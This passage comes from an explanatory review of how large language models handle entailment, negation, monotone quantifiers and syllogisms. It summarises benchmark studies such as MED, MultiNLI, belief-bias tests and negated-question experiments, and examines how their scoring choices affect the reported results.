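The last row is the fairer comparison with earlier results, because MED has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. With two labels, GPT-4 got about 69% of the 200 pairs right, ChatGPT 53%, GPT-3.5 52% and Llama 2 45%. Guessing would get 50%, so only GPT-4 was clearly better than chance. RoBERTa had scored 46% on the whole of MED after training on MultiNLI, and 78% after further training on HELP.

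We can't tell from these results whether the LLMs treated every context as upward, because Basmov and colleagues grouped the pairs by label rather than direction. Some of the differences also come from a tendency to favor one answer. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, shown in the table, tended to answer "entailment", while the March version tended to answer "neutral" and got 88% of the neutral pairs right.

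Untrained people mostly agreed with the labels, so the models were not just applying a looser standard. Other tests in the study support this. GPT-4 accepted 61% of inferences like the one from "Mike allegedly worked all night" to "Mike worked all night", while people accepted none. When a premise began with words such as "I think", GPT-4 still accepted 44% of the conclusions that would have followed without those words.

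Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step raised its scores on the neutral pairs but lowered them on almost all the entailment sets. Basmov and colleagues read a sample of its explanations and found that half of the correct answers came after a wrong explanation.

Searches of arXiv returned no MED or MoNLI scores for any frontier model released in 2025 or 2026. The 2025 pilot study by Noble and colleagues included MED pairs, but it tested only Zephyr, a small model. Evidence about stronger models comes from related tests.

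### Do the standard benchmarks still separate models?

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Three were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three were from Mistral. They tested the models on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the hardest part of ANLI, and αNLI, which asks for the more plausible of two explanations.

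Larger models scored higher than smaller ones on almost every benchmark, so the benchmarks could still distinguish between them. The exception was αNLI, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached about 85% and the largest model did no better. ANLI was the hardest benchmark, and no model scored above 70% on it.

Without worked examples in the prompt, every model did poorly on everything except αNLI. A single example improved the scores sharply, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. One example can hardly teach a model what "not" means, so much of the initial failure probably came from unfamiliarity with the task and its answer format.

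Madaan and colleagues then examined 40 of the largest Llama's errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every pair. In one pair, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign "the best". MultiNLI's label is neutral, which is correct under the strict standard because there may have been a third campaign. The model answered "entailment", as did 66 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI.

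On the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, the largest Llama matched 64.0% of the original labels and 69.7% of the majority labels from 100 people. The team also compared the probability each model gave to each of the three labels with the share of people who chose it. Their measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Larger models were closer to people, and all six were closer than chance, but they were much further from people than one group of people was from another.

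### Syllogisms and belief bias

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, as in "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." This is a downward inference because it replaces "mammals", the first argument of "all", with the narrower term "whales". The second premise states the relation between the two words, whale ⊆ mammal. The conclusion follows from the premises even though it is false. People often reject such arguments because the conclusion is implausible, and accept invalid ones because the conclusion is plausible, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

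In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 LLMs on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each: one with the premises swapped, one with the nouns replaced by invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and one with both changes. The models had to say in one word whether the conclusion followed.

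Six models scored above 95%: Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.6%), GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek V3.1. Five scored below 70%, and the smallest Llama scored 51.9%, close to chance. The best models gave the same answer to nearly all the variants, so their answers didn't depend on familiar words.

The researchers measured belief bias as each model's accuracy on syllogisms where logic and plausibility agree minus its accuracy where they conflict. The gap was positive for 12 of the 14 models and averaged 10.8 points. But a general preference for accepting or rejecting arguments also affects this gap. Syllogisms with invented words count as implausible, and the published totals imply that 64 of the 82 agreeing syllogisms are invalid while 58 of the 78 conflicting ones are valid. A model that rejected every syllogism would therefore have a gap of 52 points, even if it ignored plausibility.

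The last column below estimates the gap each model would have if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at its usual rates, whatever their conclusions.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Measured gap | Gap expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 92% | +7.9 | +4 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 79.4% | 89% | −7.9 | −9 |
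| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 72.7% | 43% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 47% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93% | −13.7 | −25 |

The thinking version of Qwen3-Next tends to reject arguments, which explains the whole gap that makes it appear strongly biased. Llama 3.3 does seem to have some belief bias, about nine points. Gemma 3 also seems to have some, but its tendency to accept arguments hid it. Almost no gap remains in the best models.

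Average accuracy here was 79.1% with four worked examples in the prompt and 82.7% with none, although worked examples had helped the base models. Asking the models to think step by step made no reliable difference.

### Learning "less than half" from examples

The best scores on syllogisms show that some LLMs can reason with familiar quantifiers. Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, tested whether LLMs find upward quantifiers easier to learn than downward ones. Each prompt had 20 examples with their answers. In one example, Alice has 8 out of 15 boxes, and the question is whether that is "the desired quantity". The model had to work out what the phrase meant from the examples and then answer a new question.

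The hidden meaning was upward (such as "more than half") in some prompts and downward (such as "less than half") in others. Wang also ran a version that stated the meaning outright. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | "More than half", hidden | "Less than half", hidden | "More than half", stated | "Less than half", stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 77.2% | 41.8% | 84.2% | 77.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 90.6% | 44.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
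| K2-65B | 92.8% | 78.4% | 94.2% | 92.8% |

All three models did worse on the downward meaning when they had to infer it, and most of the difference disappeared when the prompt stated that meaning. Both OLMo models fell below chance, so they probably answered some questions as if a larger number meant "yes".

Wang suggests that "less than half" is harder because it contains a hidden negation, as some psychologists have proposed for people. The phrase "desired quantity" may also contribute to the difficulty, because someone who has the desired quantity of something normally has enough of it, which already suggests an upward meaning. The experiment tests whether a model can guess the meaning of an expression, so a model could fail it and still draw the right inferences from "less than half".

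### "Not" inside the sentence

The simplest test of negation changes only the negation. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave small open models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a second claim must be true, must be false or could not be determined. Given that statement, "John visited PlaceA" must be false, while "John visited PlaceB" can't be determined.

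Three of the seven models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B) scored above 85% on each of three tests. The other four scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events. Qwen3-8B scored 98.9% even on the hardest test, in which two of the three statements were irrelevant.

Doan and colleagues also swapped parts of the models' internal vectors between prompts, as Geiger and colleagues had done with BERT. In Qwen3-8B, they found a part that behaved like a record of whether the claim was negated. Replacing it changed the answer as predicted at least 88% of the time in every control test, so this model seems to compare the two polarities, at least for these sentences. But they deliberately left out monotonicity. Their task never requires the kind of inference MoNLI tests, such as working out that someone who did not visit a city did not visit a capital.

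Larger models have trouble with negation in a different task, question answering. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", and counted how often the model gave the same answer.

| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
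| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |

These rates are averages over several datasets. The open models repeated an answer more often when their confidence in it had been higher. Inside four of these models, the researchers found that negation weakened the original answer and strengthened a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". When the original answer had strong support, the weakening was not always enough to change the answer.

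This is good evidence that those four models process "not" incorrectly, but weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, whose internal workings the researchers did not examine. Few people ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as the user's mistake and name the capital. The task also doesn't involve entailment, so a model could repeat "Madrid" and still label every MoNLI pair correctly.

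Results also depend on the language. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) introduces two entailment datasets in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian, with paired examples that differ in negation. Models were more accurate in English than in Czech or German. Larger models sometimes handled negation better, whereas earlier studies had found little benefit from size.

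Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, tested GPT-5.2 and six open models on words such as "only", "also" and "even". Some of their 5,737 pairs involve monotonicity. For example, "Even freshmen are attending" does not entail "Even freshmen in the faculty of literature are attending". The models did well on simple problems, but all of them struggled when two sentences looked alike but differed in meaning.

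The Japanese sentences for "Only Taro came" and "Taro did not come" contradict each other, but both use a negative verb and they differ by a single particle. The models often got such pairs wrong with high confidence. These errors resemble the word-overlap shortcut that HANS revealed in BERT.

"Only" is also hard for the theory to classify. "Only Taro came" entails "only Taro came early", provided we assume that Taro did come early. Choi notes that linguists therefore dispute whether "only" is simply downward monotone, and that "many", like "few", has two readings. For such words, an answer that differs from the gold label is not necessarily the result of bad reasoning.

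### "Not" in the question

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests the same inferences with differently worded questions. Its 14,320 prompts cover 13 kinds of inference with "probably", "might" and "must". Some are upward inferences, such as the step from "Savir and Ashwin will probably be at the party" to "Savir will probably be at the party". Three kinds are invalid, including the step from "might" to "probably".

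They tested 29 models, with reasoning turned off where possible. The plain questions were worded like "Is it true that...?", and the negated ones like "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it not correct that...?" The last two columns combine these with the matching questions about whether a conclusion is "invalid" or "not valid".

| Model | Plain question, valid inference | Plain question, invalid inference | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
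|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 63.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 50.4% | 51.0% | 35.6% |

Across all 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". The two wordings are logically equivalent, but in ordinary English, anyone who thinks Savir will probably come would naturally answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir will probably come?" Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity.

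The two Claude models' scores fit that explanation well. If a model treated every "not correct" question as a request for agreement, its right and wrong answers would swap. Sonnet 4.6 would fall from 78.5% to 21.5%, and Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 21.9%. They actually scored 17.5% and 20.8%. The models appear to have handled the inference about as well as before but interpreted the question differently.

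The scoring of the invalid inferences also treats neutral as if it were contradiction, much as SICK's annotators sometimes did. "Savir might be at the party" does not show whether Savir will probably be there. Yet when a model is asked "Is it false that Savir will probably be there?", the test counts "yes" as the correct answer. The models could only answer yes or no, so they had no way to answer that the premise leaves the question open.

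This affects the study's main result, that only nine of the 29 models beat chance. The researchers scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no". Opus 4.7 scored 57%, mostly because it answered only 24.8% of the negated questions about invalid inferences correctly. Even so, only ten models beat chance on the plain questions alone. Many of the smaller models favored one answer. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and rejected 3% of the invalid ones.

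### Does reasoning before answering help?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. The clearest evidence of what these steps contribute comes from running one model with different amounts of reasoning. Jiang and Zhai (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave the model a shuffled list of who was directly in front of whom in a line of 4 to 1,024 people, then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. They also reworded each problem, for example by changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy".

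| Reasoning effort | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Even a little reasoning removed most of the errors, but some sensitivity to wording remained. In a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the reworded problems. The task involves no quantifiers, so it shows how much reasoning can help with simple relations but provides little evidence about monotonicity.

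Reasoning models had mixed results on syllogisms. GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.5%, but the thinking version of Qwen3-Next scored 72.7%, below the 79.4% of the version that answers directly. The thinking version almost never accepted an invalid argument, but it rejected more than half of the valid ones. Poddar and colleagues do not establish why.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared four reasoning models with three that answer directly, using 200 problems that cover ten patterns of inference. Formal logic and everyday judgement agree on some of these patterns and conflict on others.

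| Inference | Valid in standard logic? | Acceptable in everyday reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| It must be raining or snowing → it must be raining | no | no |
| You are obliged to tell the truth → you are obliged to tell the truth or lie | yes | no |
| You may have cake or fruit → you may have cake | no | yes |
| 2 + 2 does not equal 5 → if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside | yes | no |

The first three inferences depend on monotonicity. "Obliged to" creates an upward context, and "tell the truth or lie" is more general than "tell the truth", so the second inference is valid. The step from "sang" to "sang or danced" is valid for the same reason, but BERT usually rejected steps of this kind.

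The reasoning models were nearly perfect when logic and everyday judgement agreed. When logic and everyday judgement conflicted, the models matched everyday judgement much less often, and almost never in the blue car example. In one case, a Qwen model worked through the definition of "if" in formal logic and concluded that the inference holds. Models without built-in reasoning often came closer to everyday judgement when the prompt asked them to think step by step. These included some models trained from the same base model as a reasoning model.

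The study therefore found a difference in how models interpret "follows". By the strict standard, accepting the inference about the blue car is correct. But the reasoning models didn't always apply that standard, since they did comparatively well at accepting the inference about cake. The everyday labels are the researchers' own, based on work in logic and linguistics, and no survey of ordinary people confirmed them.

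A test's purpose determines which meaning of entailment it should reward. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses the phrase "entailment by democracy" for labels that record what most people accept. Such labels suit a study of how people use language, but a model can score well on them by copying people's mistakes. A model that follows formal logic should do better on MED's labels than on MultiNLI's. Grok 4.7's low score on MultiNLI may be an example.

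Instructions can change which standard a model applies. Ozeki and colleagues found that telling models to follow formal logic worked much better than telling them to use common sense. They scored models on problems where the two standards conflict, from −1 for always following everyday judgement to 1 for always following formal logic. With the common-sense instruction, no model scored below about −0.65, and the two GPT-OSS models stayed near zero. Stating the strict standard in the prompt can therefore reduce the ambiguity when testing a current LLM on MED. Basmov and colleagues asked about "true, false or neutral" without specifying which standard to apply.
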